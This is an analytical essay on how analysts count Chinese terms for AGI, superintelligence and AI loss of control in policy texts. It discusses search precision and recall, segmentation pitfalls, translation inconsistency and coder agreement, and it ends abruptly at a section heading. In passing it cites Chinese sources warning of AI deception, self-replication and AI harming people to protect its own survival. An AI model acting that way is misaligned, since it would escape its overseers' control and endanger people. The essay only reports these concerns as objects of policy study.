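# Counting AGI and loss-of-control terms in Chinese texts

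## What is counted, in which texts, and by whom

Analysts of Chinese AI policy often track the Chinese terms for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can handle most of the tasks a person can), for superintelligence, and for AI that escapes human control. The texts range from summaries of Politburo meetings to research papers. Some analysts actually count the terms. More of them read single documents closely, or sort lists of papers by hand, and then report that a term has appeared, has spread or is missing. They usually treat the result as evidence of how seriously people in China take the possibility that AI could do very great harm.

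Counts of the word for AI in China's current five-year plan range from 30 to 53. The legislature approved the plan on 12 March 2026 (Harris, *Plenums and Plans in China*, 2026). In the official text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), the word occurs 53 times, including in headings and boxes. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, counted 52, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) puts the number at 30. It gives no counting rule, but counting passages instead of single occurrences would produce a much lower number, because 17 of the 53 occurrences are in one box about spreading AI through the economy, including seven in the box's title and headings.

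The term for AGI occurs once, in half a sentence about exploring paths towards it, and readers disagree about what this shows. Concordia AI reads the wording as deliberately cautious. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, a briefing by the consultancy Trivium China, takes "exploring" as a sign that Beijing doubts that today's methods are the only route to more general AI. In a forum discussion under the post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant argued instead that the sentence will commit state resources, while another replied that the term may only mean "general-purpose AI". Interpretations of the larger count also differ. Chorzempa took his count of 52 as a measure of how central AI has become for China's leaders, while Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone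 on AI "remarkably subdued".

Counting AGI and loss-of-control terms in Chinese texts raises two questions. The first is how often the words occur and whether the people who write them mean the same thing each time. The second is what the answer shows about catastrophic-risk concern, the judgement that AI could cause very large harm and that this calls for action. An analyst can answer the first question correctly and still have very little evidence about the second.

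### The words

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). *Rengong zhineng* is the ordinary Chinese for artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general, or suited to many uses. Translators therefore write "artificial general intelligence", "general AI" or "general-purpose AI". English readers take the first to mean a machine as able as a person, and the last to mean a versatile product. Chinese authors also use the English letters "AGI". Three pages before its one sentence on AGI, the National People's Congress text lists, in a box of frontier research projects, building a 类脑通用智能系统, a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". A search for the exact AGI term will not find this phrase, and it is up to the analyst whether to count it with the AGI terms.

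The usual words for AI far beyond human ability are 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*, "superintelligence") and 超级人工智能 ("super artificial intelligence"). Neither occurs in the five-year plan.

失控 (*shikong*) means loss of control. It is an everyday word that can describe a skidding car as well as a machine its operators can no longer control, and writers who mean the second often use other wording, such as a phrase about AI escaping human control. The plan, the most important Chinese planning document of 2026, doesn't contain 失控 either, so a count of superintelligence and loss-of-control terms in it comes to zero, although it has a passage on managing AI risk over the technology's whole life cycle.

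Much of that passage, and of Chinese writing on AI risk in general, depends on a fourth word, 安全 (*anquan*), which covers both "safety" and "security". In the five-year plan, Chapter 52 deals with 粮食安全, the assured supply of grain, which English speakers would call food security, and Chapter 53 deals with 食品药品安全, food and drug safety. Even translators who know the field well can switch between the two English words. In DigiChina's forum, the cybersecurity analyst Mei Danowski translated the plan's 安全可靠 products as "secure and reliable" in one paragraph and "safe and reliable" in another.

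Context often helps less with AI than with grain. When the plan's drafters ask for research on AI *anquan* technology, they may mean models that behave as intended, systems that hackers cannot break into, or both. Officials also place the subject in a very broad category. In a talk, *AI Policy in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described the official study materials for a major Party meeting of July 2024. The editors, who included Xi Jinping, had classed AI *anquan* as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. A rising count of "AI safety" in English translations of Chinese texts may therefore reflect worry about data leaks or public order, which is the main reason to look for the narrower loss-of-control term.

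### The texts

The same term matters more in some documents than in others. Ng sorts Chinese AI policy into layers, with directives from the top leadership first, then binding regulations, then softer measures such as voluntary standards. The table extends that order to the other kinds of text analysts search.

| Kind of text | Example | What a mention commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and Politburo readouts | Xi's remarks to a Politburo study session on AI, April 2025 | Nothing enforceable, but officials below take their direction from it |
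| Decisions of Party plenums, the full meetings of the Central Committee | The resolution of July 2024, which proposes oversight systems for AI *anquan* | State bodies have to turn it into plans and rules |
| National plans, from the five-year plan to those of the State Council, China's cabinet | The 15th Five-Year Plan; the State Council's AI plan of 2017 | Ministries and provinces have to work towards it; only a binding target fixes a result |
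| Binding regulations | The rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI | Companies have to comply |
| Voluntary standards and frameworks | The AI Safety Governance Framework of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Nobody, unless a regulator builds on it |
| Think-tank reports | Those of CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry | The institute, and at most a hint of what its ministry hears |
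| State media | A signed article in the *People's Daily* | Its author, and the editors who saw fit to print it |
| Academic papers | A journal article on AI that resists shutdown | The researchers |

More authoritative texts do not always have more legal force. Companies cannot violate a Politburo readout, but a sentence in one can lead to years of rule-making. A regulation ranks lower, but it is the first text in the table that companies can be penalized for violating. Laws outrank regulations, but China has regulated AI mostly without them. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added language on AI safety, but in March 2026 Concordia AI saw no sign that a comprehensive AI law was imminent.

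Plans need the most care, because a single plan contains promises of very different strength. The Central Committee first issues a Proposal that lists the Party's priorities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the Proposal of October 2025, calls it "highly authoritative". The plan then fills in the detail. According to its last chapter, ministries and provinces must divide up responsibility for the binding targets and for tasks such as public services and environmental protection, while the government is to create favourable conditions for non-binding targets and industrial development. Eight of the plan's 20 headline targets are binding, and none of the 20 measures AI. The closest is the non-binding target for core digital industries' share of the economy, which planners expect to reach 12.5% in 2030. The sentence on AGI has no target, date or project attached,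 and seems to be one of the weaker promises. This makes the forum argument about committed resources look too strong, although central funds do go first to the plan's major tasks and a ministry could still build a programme on that sentence.

Among lower-ranking documents, the line between binding and voluntary is less clear. Developers of generative AI services in China must enter them in a government registry and assess their own safety. Ng reported in 2024 that these assessments largely followed a technical document from TC260, a standards committee, which gave the document some of the force of a regulation. Its drafters advised developers to watch for long-term risks such as deception and self-replication by AI, but set no concrete tests for them. The committee then began turning the document into a national standard, which carries more authority, but the first draft, from May 2024, did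 not specify the long-term risks. Someone counting mentions of these risks in both texts that spring would have found them only in the technical document.

The speaker matters as much as the venue. The annual meetings of China's legislature and its political advisory body, the "Two Sessions", produce work reports, ministers' press conferences and hundreds of delegates' proposals within about two weeks. In March 2026 the delegate Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control and wanted more use of AI in cyber defence. The industry minister, Li Lecheng, said at the same gathering that AI must remain under human control. Concordia AI recorded both remarks. A simple tally would count them equally, even though Li runs a ministry that can write rules, while Qi can only make suggestions and has products to sell.

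Wording also moves between levels of government, which affects what a count can show. Chinese has a term, 提法 (*tifa*), for a fixed official wording that later Party and state texts repeat. Concordia AI noticed that the plan's language on AI risk, which includes monitoring, early warning and emergency response, closely follows what Xi had told the Politburo eleven months earlier. It also noticed that many of the plan's lines on AI development repeat an August 2025 policy almost verbatim. If ten provinces copy such wording, the count rises by ten, but perhaps only one group of people in Beijing made a decision. Wording moves upwards as well, because China has long tested policies locally before adopting them nationally. Ng knew of six provincial-level governments with policies on AGI or large models by October 2024, well before the AGI term reached the five-year plan. Those policies mainly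 promoted development.

### The organisations

Three organisations outside the Chinese government come up repeatedly in this field, and their products differ enough that their findings rarely compare directly.

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. It publishes an English-language newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, whose 31st regular brief came out in October 2026, and an annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*. It also runs a platform that tests leading models for dangerous capabilities. It reads policy texts closely, quoting new phrases, looking for their predecessors and noting how much authority each document has. Because it looks for safety content, texts that contain some are more likely to make its headlines, so its list of headlines is a poor substitute for a count. Its readings of single documents are more sober than that might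 suggest. In its account of the five-year plan, it welcomed the amount of text on AI safety but pointed out that the only concrete risks the drafters named were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, has published translations of Chinese technology policy, with commentary, since 2017. *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan' (2017)* (2017), one of the first, is a full English text of the State Council's AI plan of that year. Many people who don't read Chinese know the plan only through such translations. DigiChina's other main product is the expert forum, in which specialists each write a short comment on the same document; eight did so for Xi's message to the Politburo in 2025. The contributors don't reach a joint conclusion, so it would be a mistake to cite "DigiChina" for the view of any one of them. In the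 forum on the five-year plan, the technology analyst Paul Triolo listed exploring AGI among the ambitions of a sharper, more security-driven agenda, while the writer Johanna Costigan found the same mention restrained and observed that the government's work report for the year left AGI out.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also translates Chinese documents, but it is distinctive here for searching scientific literature. In a study based on public information, CSET researchers tried to identify who in China is working towards general AI and what steps they are taking. They rejected the label "AGI" as ambiguous, along with its usual link to human-level intelligence, and looked for work in machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces that might lead to broadly capable systems. The names, institutions and papers went into a database meant to feed a "watchboard",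 a display that would give analysts early warning of developments. A paper can qualify for such a collection without containing the term AGI, so the collection's size gives some indication of research activity but little indication of vocabulary.

Other groups make larger claims from similar material. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, draws on both policy documents and the behaviour of companies. It concluded in October 2025, five months before the five-year plan, that Beijing was pursuing AGI and the spread of everyday AI as a single project. Part of its evidence was a phrase in the 2017 plan that contains the AGI term. The field is also small. CSET's translation manager, Ben Murphy, wrote for DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan, and English-language analysts often work from the same few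 translations. When several of them read a phrase the same way, they may all be relying on one translator's choice.

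## How a search finds mentions and how it misses them

An analyst working from the Chinese originals first has to choose which strings of characters to search for. The usual procedure starts with one obvious term, the seed word. The analyst reads the passages that contain it, adds to the list any other words used there for the same idea, and searches again until no new words turn up. Someone then reads a sample of the hits to see how many are relevant, and a sample of other passages to see what the list missed.

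### Building the list

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, followed the first half of this procedure. They studied how leading people in both countries talk about the most serious dangers of AI, such as new weapons of mass destruction or systems that escape human control. For the Chinese half, they first searched for 通用人工智能, the AGI term, and found further keywords in the results. The two they name are 生存风险 ("existential risk") and 对齐 ("alignment", making an AI system's goals match people's). They searched in simplified characters, the script of mainland China, and gave priority to officials and to academics at institutions that advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated sources that had no English version.

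The result is a set of quotations, seven of them on safety and security in China. Computer scientists at Peking University warn that an "intelligence explosion" would by default end in catastrophe, and the network-security specialist Fang Binxing writes about AI that harms people to protect its own survival. In English, none of the seven contains any of the three keywords. Wasil and Durgin seem to have used the keywords to find documents and authors, then picked out the sentences by reading. The references for three of the seven point to a single website that presents Chinese scientists' views on AI safety, so someone else had probably already done part of the sorting.

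Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledge extreme risks or other threats to safety and security. (Two of the seven statements are about illegal or politically forbidden content, which their author, TC260, treats as a matter of *anquan*.) They weren't trying to describe the debate over whether the extreme risks are real, and they say their approach is neither systematic nor comprehensive. Their quotations show that prominent people in China say such things, but not how common the statements are, because there is no total to divide by. The paper would be the same however many Chinese articles dismissed existential risk. The search also can't be repeated exactly, since the paper gives only examples of the keywords.

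People seem to be much better at recognising good keywords than at recalling them. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, described a set of 10,000 Twitter posts containing the word "healthcare" to 43 people, mostly politics undergraduates, and asked them to list words that would pick out the posts about Obamacare, the American health-insurance reform. The median participant listed eight words. Together they produced 149 different words, 66% of which were each listed by only one person. In a second test, on the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, the figure was 59%. No two people gave the same list, yet almost all the words looked obviously relevant once somebody had written them down.

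King and colleagues then ran all 43 Boston lists over the posts and scored the tone of what each one retrieved. Some lists would have led a researcher to conclude that public conversation after the bombing was extremely negative, others that it was fairly positive. Posts about the attack and posts about community spirit used different vocabularies, so the result depended on which vocabulary a list covered better. The same could easily happen with Chinese texts on AI. An author who fears that AI will escape may write 失控 ("loss of control"), while an official who wants to reassure may write 可控 ("controllable"). Searching only for 失控 would overstate the level of worry in the corpus.

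King and colleagues' remedy is to have a computer propose words and a person choose among them. The user marks off a small set of texts that are certainly on topic, and a program learns to tell these from a larger, mixed set. The texts in the mixed set that it wrongly assigns to the first set probably share its subject. The program ranks the words that distinguish these texts, and also the words typical of irrelevant texts, so that the user can exclude those texts. For posts about the Paris attacks of November 2015, "paris" alone was too broad, since a climate conference was about to open in the city. The researchers kept only posts that also contained a word like "raid" and none like "climate". Searches for 失控 need similar filtering. But when the researchers cut the share of relevant posts to 1%, the proposed words became unreliable after the first few. Passages about losing control of AI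 are probably rarer than that in a general collection of Chinese policy texts.

### Precision, recall and the correction

Precision is the share of search hits that are true mentions. Recall is the share of all true mentions in the corpus that the search finds. A longer list of terms usually raises recall and lowers precision.

An analyst who has estimates of both can correct a raw count. Hits multiplied by precision gives the number of true mentions that the search found. These are only a part of all the true mentions, and recall is the size of that part, so dividing by recall gives the total:

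true mentions ≈ hits × precision ÷ recall

The numbers in the next table are invented. In this example, an analyst searches one year's Chinese standards and policy texts for 失控 and does the same two years later.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hits for 失控 | 200 | 400 |
| Precision | 60% | 36% |
| True mentions among the hits | 120 | 144 |
| Recall | 50% | 60% |
| Estimated true mentions in the corpus | 240 | 240 |

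The number of hits doubles while the number of true mentions stays flat. Most of the extra hits are about something else, such as burning car batteries, which lowers precision. Some writers who used to write "escape from human control" have also switched to the shorter 失控, which raises recall because the search now catches a kind of passage it used to miss. Someone who looked only at the hits would report that talk of losing control of AI had doubled, and correcting for precision but not recall would still show growth of 20%.

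Even a search with poor precision and recall can measure growth correctly if both are the same in the two years compared, because they cancel out when the analyst divides the later estimate by the earlier one. The growth in raw hits then equals the true growth. Analysts have little reason to expect such stability in Chinese writing on AI, because the vocabulary is new and an official wording can spread quickly once a leader has used it.

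To estimate precision, the analyst reads a random sample of hits. If the sample were 100 of the 400 hits in Year 3, the estimate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Even if the analyst knew recall exactly, the true total could be anywhere between about 185 and 295, a range too wide to distinguish a real rise of a fifth from no change.

Recall is harder to measure, because the mentions that the search missed are not among the hits. The direct method is to read a random sample of the whole corpus, but if one document in 200 contains a mention, reading 400 documents will turn up only about two, too few for a useful estimate. A method that requires less reading is to take a smaller set that should be rich in mentions, such as all paragraphs containing both 人工智能 (AI) and 控制 ("control"), read all of it, and count how many of the true mentions the list of search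 terms would have caught. The resulting estimate strictly applies only to that set. For example, a paragraph about AI that copies itself onto other computers may contain neither "loss" nor "control", in which case the test would leave it out.

### Where Chinese text misleads a search

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words must first decide where each one begins and ends. This step is called segmentation, and many strings can be divided in more than one way. *Exploring Lexical, Syntactic, and Semantic Features for Chinese Textual Entailment* (2015) gives the example 研究生命還有多少年. If the first word is 研究 ("to research"), the question is how many more years one can do research. If it is 研究生 ("graduate student"), the question is how much longer the student will live. The best program in a 2012 contest scored just under 95% on a measure that combines precision and recall.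 Later programs do better but still have trouble with words missing from their training texts. *Word Segmentation for Asian Languages* (2024) lists technical terminology among the common sources of this trouble, and new names for kinds of AI are an example. If a program splits 通用人工智能 into 通用 ("general") and 人工智能 ("AI"), a count of the whole term as one word will be zero.

The analyst can skip segmentation and search for the string of characters. This is fairly safe for a six-character term like 通用人工智能, but short words turn up by accident. *Some Chances and Challenges in Applying Language Technologies to Historical Studies* (2012) describes a search of historical texts for 能源, today's word for "energy". Most of the hits came from the middle of 不能源源而來, a phrase about something that cannot keep coming indefinitely. 失控 can also turn up by accident. The housing ministry's national standard on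 soil erosion at construction projects (2018) includes the term 土壤流失控制比, a ratio for the control of soil loss. The last character of 流失 ("loss") and the first of 控制 ("control") together spell 失控.

Much more often, 失控 really is the word on the page but has nothing to do with AI. Chinese writers also use it for skidding cars, epidemics, prices and crowds. In a corpus of standards, the largest source of false matches may be 热失控 ("thermal runaway"), the process by which an overheating battery catches fire. The China Association of Automobile Manufacturers drafted a standard on safety requirements and test methods for thermal runaway in electric vehicles. Its Chinese title contains both 失控 and 安全 (*anquan*), so requiring the two terms together would not exclude it. Excluding 热失控 wouldn't be enough either, because the association's drafting note also uses 电池失控 ("battery out of control"). Requiring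 人工智能 in the same sentence works better, although it misses sentences that use "the model" or "the agent" instead. Line breaks also need to be removed before searching, because a search will otherwise miss any term split across two lines, as 保证 ("to guarantee") is in the drafting note.

The opposite error is to miss a passage that expresses the idea without the search term, and it is harder to notice. Cugurullo's 2026 article in the *Journal of Jishou University*, titled in English *The Obscure Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, has an abstract of a few sentences that refers five times to AI being out of human control, either to report the idea or to dispute it. The wordings are 失去控制 ("lose control"), 摆脱人类的控制 ("escape human control"), 失控, 不可控 ("uncontrollable") and 失去了对人工智能的控制 ("lost control over AI"). A search for 失控 finds one of the five, a recall of 20%. Adding 失去控制 to the search finds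 the first wording but not the last, because the characters for "over AI" come between "lost" and "control".

Other authors discuss loss of control without using "lose" or "escape". Many readers would count TC260's advice on deception and self-replication, which Wasil and Durgin quote, as an example. Reassurances are harder to classify, because an official who says that AI must stay "always under human control" may be thinking of runaway machines or may only want a person to approve a machine's decisions. The analyst needs a rule for such sentences before the counting starts, but there is no agreed definition of loss of control, so other analysts can reasonably reject the rule.

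Searching for English abbreviations can produce both false matches and missed mentions. A search for "AGI" that ignores capitalization also finds "agile", "fragile" and "imaging", as well as AgI, the chemical formula of silver iodide, which appears in texts on cloud seeding. The usual fix in English is to count the three letters only where they form a separate word, but this can miss mentions in Chinese. Many programs class Chinese characters as letters, so they find no word boundary in 迈向AGI时代 ("towards the AGI era") and skip it. Some Chinese texts also contain full-width letters, ＡＧＩ, which computers store as different characters from the ordinary ones, so a search for "AGI" can miss them.

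On social media, people may refer to a subject only by abbreviations. King and colleagues tested their method on Chinese posts about the fall of the politician Bo Xilai in 2012, when websites were blocking the names of those involved. Users wrote "bxl" for Bo, "hwd" for the murdered British businessman Neil Heywood, and characters that sound like the name of the police chief Wang Lijun. There is no sign that people writing about AGI have had to do this, but an analyst who moves from official documents to social media can't assume that the official terms will find mentions there.

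### Denials, quotations and translations

A mention is an occurrence of the term in the sense the analyst is looking for. It counts even if the writer doesn't believe the danger is real.

An article by Federico Cugurullo, an Italian professor of geography at Trinity College Dublin, is a good test. Pan Jinqian, a doctoral student at a school of Marxism in Shandong, translated the text, and the journal published it in May 2026. The translation contains the phrase 人工智能失控论, the "AI loss-of-control thesis", which is Cugurullo's name for the claim that ever more powerful systems are escaping human control and may soon stop serving human purposes. He rejects this claim, calling the uncontrollability of AI a myth. In his view, a few powerful parties tightly control how AI is made and spread, and the public has no democratic say in their decisions.

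The phrase is a true mention, because 失控 has exactly the sense in question. An analyst who excluded it because Cugurullo disagrees with the thesis would be counting agreement instead of mentions, and only texts that agree would remain in the count. Wasil and Durgin's search could have found the article, since their keyword 对齐 occurs in its Chinese title, but their preference for statements acknowledging the risk would then have removed it. Counting the phrase without comment is just as misleading, because a reader of the total would take it for a Chinese scholar's worry, when Cugurullo is not Chinese and is arguing against the worry. The analyst has to keep the mention and also record what the author does with the idea and where the text comes from. A translation is still evidence about China, because it shows that a translator and an editor thought the piece worth printing. They may well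 have been attracted by its Marxism.

Quotations need the same two notes. Wasil and Durgin quote the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who told a US Senate committee in 2023 that loss of control could become possible within a few years. If a Chinese newspaper reported the testimony, it would use 失控 in the right sense, but the opinion would still be Bengio's. Joint statements are an intermediate case. In 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, signed a declaration with Bengio and others that named misuse and loss of control as possible sources of catastrophe. Because they signed it, leaving it out of a Chinese count would be odd, but the text doesn't show who proposed the phrase. Wasil and Durgin list such declarations under a separate heading, which seems the best solution.

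Hits in reference lists and author details are easier to dismiss because they are not mentions. The references to Cugurullo's article contain "artificial general intelligence" three times and "superintelligence" three times, always in the title of a foreign book or paper. The Chinese name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, 北京通用人工智能研究院, contains the whole AGI term, so a paper by one of its researchers can produce a hit in the author details. A program can remove most of these hits by ignoring those parts of a paper.

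### Checking by hand

No search rule handles all these cases correctly. *Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart 2013), a guide to automated text analysis for political scientists, warns that such methods are "no substitute for careful thought and close reading" and calls for validating a method anew for each problem. A search that worked well on newspapers may fail on technical standards.

To validate a count of 失控, researchers would first write rules for handling denials, quotations and reassurances. Two people who read Chinese would then judge the same hits separately, ideally without knowing the year of each text, since a reader who expects concern to have grown may judge later passages more generously. The share of hits on which they agree gives a rough idea of how clear the rules are. The hits have to be sampled separately from each year and each kind of text, because an overall average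 would hide a change in precision like the one in the invented example. Measuring recall requires another sample, drawn from texts in which the search found nothing.

Many of the texts that analysts of Chinese AI policy care about most contain few enough hits to read them all. The five-year plan, for example, has one sentence on AGI. Reading even 200 hits is quicker than designing a sample, and it removes the uncertainty about precision that comes from sampling. Sampling becomes necessary with newspaper archives and journal databases, where the hits can run to thousands. The full list of search terms and exclusions, together with the readers' verdicts, would fit in a short appendix, and another analyst could use it to run the same count a year later.

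## Whether the terms keep one meaning

Reading hits by hand helps only if the readers can tell what the term means each time. A total for 通用人工智能, the AGI term, combines sentences by ministries, companies and journalists. If the ministries mean versatile software and the companies mean a machine as able as a person, the total doesn't show how often either idea appears. Consistency is the degree to which texts use a term with only one meaning and express that meaning with only one term. Many readers depend on English versions, so it also matters whether translators render the same Chinese the same way.

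### Measuring consistency

The two people who judge hits separately can also sort them by sense, to find out whether a word keeps one meaning. The percentage of hits on which they agree overstates how reliable the sorting is, because two people who both put most hits in one category will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. In the invented example below, two coders sort 100 hits for 通用人工智能.

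| | Coder B: human-level AI | Coder B: general-purpose AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: human-level AI | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Coder A: general-purpose AI | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The coders agree on 80 hits. Each put a quarter of the hits in the first category and three quarters in the second, so chance alone would make them agree on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 62.5%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

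kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

Both coders classified a quarter of the hits as being about human-level AI, but they agreed on only 15 of the 35 hits that at least one of them classified that way. An analyst with these results shouldn't report that a quarter of the mentions are about human-level AI.

Kappa measures agreement between coders, so it can be high even when a word clearly has two meanings. If both coders assign the same 50 hits to one sense and the same 50 others to the second, kappa is 1. A low kappa can come from vague texts or vague instructions. The analyst therefore also needs to know how many hits have each sense.

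To measure whether one meaning keeps one word, the analyst collects passages that express the same idea in any wording, then calculates each wording's share. One divided by the sum of the squared shares gives the effective number of variants. Suppose 80 of 100 passages about AI escaping control use 失控, and four other wordings have five passages each. The effective number is 1 ÷ (0.80² + 4 × 0.05²), or about 1.5. It is 5 in the abstract of Cugurullo's article, where five wordings occur once each. The number falls towards 1 when officials settle on a fixed wording.

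For translations, the simplest measure is to put several English versions of one Chinese phrase side by side and count the pairs that agree.

### General AI or AGI

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think that English speakers read too much into the Chinese wording. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat*, they traced "AGI" and 通用人工智能 to the same circle of researchers. Ben Goertzel popularised the English term in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese one for the same concept. Goertzel later said that he preferred Wang's word order, with "general" first, but kept "AGI" because people might misconstrue "GAI". Hannas and Chang said their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese.

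Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) had earlier argued nearly the opposite in *China's Advanced AI Research*. They wrote that Chinese speakers, by putting "general" in front of "artificial intelligence", had avoided suggesting that a machine must copy human intelligence. They based this on hundreds of documents, in which the term seemed to mean broadly capable AI that might fall short of human ability, match it or exceed it. They also hoped that 人工通用智能, a rare variant with the English word order, would not catch on. Neither statement comes with a count of how many documents used the term in each sense.

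CSET's own English has varied too. In January 2025 it published a translation of Yuan's *Song-Chun Zhu* (2025), an interview with the computer scientist Zhu Songchun. The translator used "general purpose AI" and explained in a note that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable form of AI, while "AGI" implies a resemblance to human cognition. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), published the same month, used "general artificial intelligence" and defined it as computers reaching or exceeding human skill at most or all tasks. By May, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) had "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" in its subtitle. Someone counting "AGI" in these three publications would find a rise caused by CSET's choice of English terms rather than by a change in Chinese usage.

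The argument from origins is limited, because a ministry official writing twenty years later may not use the term as Wang intended. The parentheses are better evidence because they show that an author considers the two terms equivalent, but they don't show what the author means by either. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese AI labs define AGI as "smart enough to do human work", which is ambitious but much more modest than the godlike machine some people associate with the term.

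The case for reading 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" is strongest in official texts. In spring 2023 the Politburo used the term in a published statement, and a *People's Daily* article then explained it by contrasting it with specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from early 2025, stages a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about whether China is racing towards AGI. The Believer argues that human-level AI must have come up in the Politburo meeting, because everyone was discussing AGI in the months after ChatGPT came out. The Skeptic takes the *People's Daily* article as proof that the leaders meant systems with many uses. The Believer objects that the article is almost two years old and cites a newer one from the same newspaper.

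Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, sides with the Skeptic, but the *People's Daily* passage he quotes describes something more ambitious than either of them suggests. Its author also calls general AI "strong AI" and describes a system that generalises as people do, recalls related experience and solves new problems creatively. Such a system falls between a versatile product and superintelligence, so coders would need a category for it. With only the two categories in the invented table, they could easily disagree about how to classify the most authoritative explanation of the term.

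Beijing's 2023 municipal measures use the term in their title, and specialists also disagree about them. Chan translates it as "general-purpose AI" and finds the content hardly different from any other AI policy, with support for computing power, data, models and applications. The Jamestown Foundation calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable, and quotes a line about exploring new paths towards it through brain-inspired systems and AI with a physical body. Most of the measures fit Chan's reading, but the line about new paths fits Jamestown's.

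In government texts, "general-purpose AI" seems the better default translation of 通用人工智能. The industry ministry's funding round for 通用人工智能, which ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites, asked for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors, far fewer than a serious attempt at human-level AI was thought to need in 2025. The 2026 five-year plan refers to AGI only briefly, and Concordia AI judged from this that Beijing was still focused on near-term applications. Neither point rules out that some officials mean something more ambitious.

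Company leaders often use the English letters, and often mean something stronger. Chan quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and also predicted superintelligence that improves itself. In the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, the editor's note to Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* also describes AGI as human-level intelligence. Counting the letters and the characters separately might therefore capture part of the difference in meaning. However, these examples are hand-picked, and Zhu Songchun doesn't fit the pattern. He uses the characters, but in Yuan's article he says general AI must complete unlimited tasks, notice by itself what needs doing and make decisions based on its own values. CSET's translator may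 be right about most Chinese writers, but "general purpose AI" is too weak a translation of Zhu's term.

The idea of broadly capable AI also has several names. Hannas and colleagues found 通用性的人工智能 in a 2021 announcement by Alibaba's research academy. A search for the usual term misses this phrase because it has two extra characters in the middle. Zhu uses 通用智能体, "general intelligence agents". Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2025 of a transition from weak to strong AI.

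### One phrase from 2017

The State Council's 2017 AI plan includes the phrase 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 (literally "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theories") in a box of basic research topics. Grammatically, 通用 ("general") can describe either the AI or the models, so the phrase could mean mathematical models of general AI or AI models that work for many purposes.

Four English versions translate the phrase in three different ways. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) has "common AI data models", where "data" must be a mistake for "mathematical". The Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2023) and the Jamestown Foundation both have "general artificial intelligence", and Chan has "AGI". Only one of the six possible pairs agrees. A search for "artificial general intelligence" would find none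 of the four.

The two full translations of the plan also disagree elsewhere:

| What the plan's drafters ask for | DigiChina | Foundation for Law and International Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| General AI models | "common AI" | "general artificial intelligence" |
| A capacity to assess AI *anquan* by 2025 | "security assessment" | "safety assessment" |
| *Anquan* in applications | "secure and controllable" | "safe and controllable" |
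| AI that copes well with new situations | "strong generalization capabilities" | "strong ability" |

The context favours the modest reading of 通用. The phrase comes last in an item on big-data intelligence, after topics such as decision-making with incomplete information. Three items later, the drafters ask for 通用 computing methods for swarm intelligence, and DigiChina again translates the word as "common" and the Foundation for Law and International Affairs as "general". There the word almost certainly means "suited to many uses". Hannas and Chang's evidence doesn't help much here, because no "AGI" in parentheses follows the phrase. The phrase probably means general-purpose models, but it is so short that a careful coder would mark it "unclear".

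The plan does contain more ambitious aims, but it describes them in other terms. Its drafters want combined human and machine intelligence that approaches or exceeds the human level, and sensing beyond human ability. A count of the AGI term, used as a measure of ambition, would therefore include a phrase that is probably modest and miss several that are plainly ambitious.

The date when the AGI term entered national policy also depends on what this phrase means. CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research* dates China's declared intent to build AGI to the 2017 plan. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the 2026 plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI, which can be true only if the 2017 phrase means something else. The Jamestown Foundation takes both positions. It quotes the phrase as proof that general AI was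 a target from the start, then says that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use 通用人工智能 by name, although the phrase it quotes contains all six characters.

### AGI as a brand

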